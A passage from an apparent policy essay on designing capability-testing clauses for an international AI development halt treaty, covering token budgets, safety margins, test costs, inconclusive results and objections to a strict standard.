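| 40 million | 12.1 hours | Halt | Halt |
| 50 million | 14 hours | Halt | Halt |

A cleverer party would test at 20 million tokens, a generous-looking limit eight times AISI's original one. The model's result would still fall just under the threshold if the clause had no margin. With the margin, honest testers could stop at 10 million tokens, because the result would already require a halt.

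The party could fairly object that AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so six runs of each give 36 results. An observed success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, even if all six tasks were equally hard. With 24 such tasks, the margin would fall below seven points. The parties should build those tasks before the treaty takes effect, because afterwards each side will know which result it wants.

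### What the tests would cost

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, so running each task six times takes 1,368 runs. AISI paid an average of $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that rate, one measurement would cost about $14,000.

The full clause requires measurements with two scaffolds, three measurements after fine-tuning and one by the second team, which would bring the total cost to about $82,000. Staff would cost more, at $400,000 for ten specialists working for two months at an assumed $20,000 a month each.

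Week-long tasks cost far more because agents need more tokens for them. The earlier estimate for 50 tasks at a billion tokens per run was $360,000 per measurement, or about $2.2 million for all six.

Somebody also has to build the tasks and time people on them. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a METR researcher explains that longer tasks need people with more specialised skills, who cost more and fail more often. If half of all attempts fail, timing three successful attempts at a 40-hour task takes about 240 hours of paid work. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs $24,000, compared with $600 for a one-hour task. Fifty 40-hour tasks would cost $1.2 million.

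Rein was unsure how METR could keep extending its suite affordably. One option is to collect tasks from work that people have done, which would avoid paying them to do it again. Another is to create new tasks and have language models or people judge the results. But collected tasks may already be in a model's training data, and a treaty would need rules for disputes over the judge's decisions.

On these assumptions, a first full test with week-long tasks would cost nearly $4 million, including staff. Later tests would be cheaper as long as the tasks stayed secret.

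### What an inconclusive test should trigger

A treaty could account for uncertainty by using the whole confidence interval for an agent's task horizon. Development would continue if the entire interval were below the trigger and stop if it were all above. If the interval included the trigger, the result would be inconclusive. Under this rule, the developer would benefit from a more precise test, whereas a rule based only on the central estimate would let it rely on a lucky low result.

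Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. With an eight-hour threshold and no margin, that result would be inconclusive. A margin of two would lower the trigger to four hours, below the whole interval. With a 40-hour threshold, the same margin would put the trigger at 20 hours, and the result would again be inconclusive.

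An inconclusive result should trigger a temporary hold, for example of 60 days, because otherwise the developer would gain time from every dispute. During the hold, the developer could keep using models that had already passed, but it could not use the disputed model for AI research or train a successor. Testers would use the time to add tasks, repair faults and make more runs.

When the result is still unclear at the end, the consequence should depend on the reason. If the developer has withheld logs, tools or access, the model should count as having crossed the threshold. The right consequence is harder to determine when the task suite is too easy, because the developer cannot be blamed for that. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were designed to take 16 hours or more.

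A halt is the better default when a model is too strong for the test to measure, because letting development continue would reward the developer for building such a model. The parties should pay for harder tasks in advance, so that a rival cannot force a halt by refusing to fund them. The halt should end as soon as a valid test shows that the model's task horizon is below the trigger.

### Objections to a strict standard

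The strongest models may reach the threshold only with budgets that few people can afford. Ord argues that using more inference compute could make the first human-level systems more expensive than human workers. Policymakers and safety researchers might then be able to study such systems before they changed society. A strict test could trigger a halt during that period, before the ability had much practical use.

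The clause's cost ceiling partly answers this objection. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost $800 for an eight-hour task, enough to buy about 670 million tokens at $1,200 per billion. AISI's agents needed far fewer tokens to show a 14-hour horizon. Abilities that cost more than human labour would count only if the parties chose a higher ceiling.

Expensive abilities can also become cheap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra's successful cyber runs cost substantially less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. Ord describes another way this can happen: a developer runs a model with a lot of extra compute, then trains a new one to match its answers without the extra compute. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, improved by repeating this process many times. Its final version played at a professional level even without the compute-heavy search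 it had used in training. Ord is unsure whether the method will work as well for language models.

Some users need only a few successes, and Ord notes that somebody could use 100,000 times as much inference compute on a small number of important tasks. He also suggests that regulators could rely more on capability tests "assuming significant inference compute budgets". For a halt agreement, performance at the largest inference budgets matters most, because developers are among the few who can already afford them.

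Sharing elicitation methods could spread the abilities that the treaty is meant to contain, which is a serious drawback. Sharing token limits and run counts gives away little, but an unusually good scaffold or set of training examples could help a rival get much more from its own models. If getting past a plateau takes substantial engineering, the method that achieved it is valuable. Anthropic's redactions from METR's October assessment show how far a company may go to protect such information.

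The clause therefore makes only the settings public and keeps scaffold code, training examples and transcripts at the test site. Members of the second team would still leave with ideas. A one-year ban on working for a developer would slow the spread of those ideas, but would also make it harder to recruit skilled testers.

Poorer states may be unable to pay for such tests. A state whose companies can train frontier models can probably afford a few million dollars, but many other parties could not check a rival's report. A common fund for tasks and second teams would give them results they could rely on without employing their own specialists.

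Exempting smaller developers would be risky. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. With 10,000 times as much inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Smaller developers could instead start with the 186-run screening test, which would cost about $1,900 at AISI's average price. They would need the full test only if the result came near the trigger.

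A fixed standard would also become outdated quickly, as models outgrow its tasks and token budgets. Settings that work well for one model may work badly for the next. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even as average performance rose.

The treaty should therefore fix the procedure and let a technical body update the tasks, the reference scaffold and the starting budget. A majority vote could be enough to strengthen a setting, while weakening one would require unanimous agreement. No single government could then keep an outdated test to protect its own developers. But a hostile majority could keep demanding larger budgets until almost any model crossed the threshold. The cost ceiling would limit that tactic, provided that changing it also required unanimous agreement.
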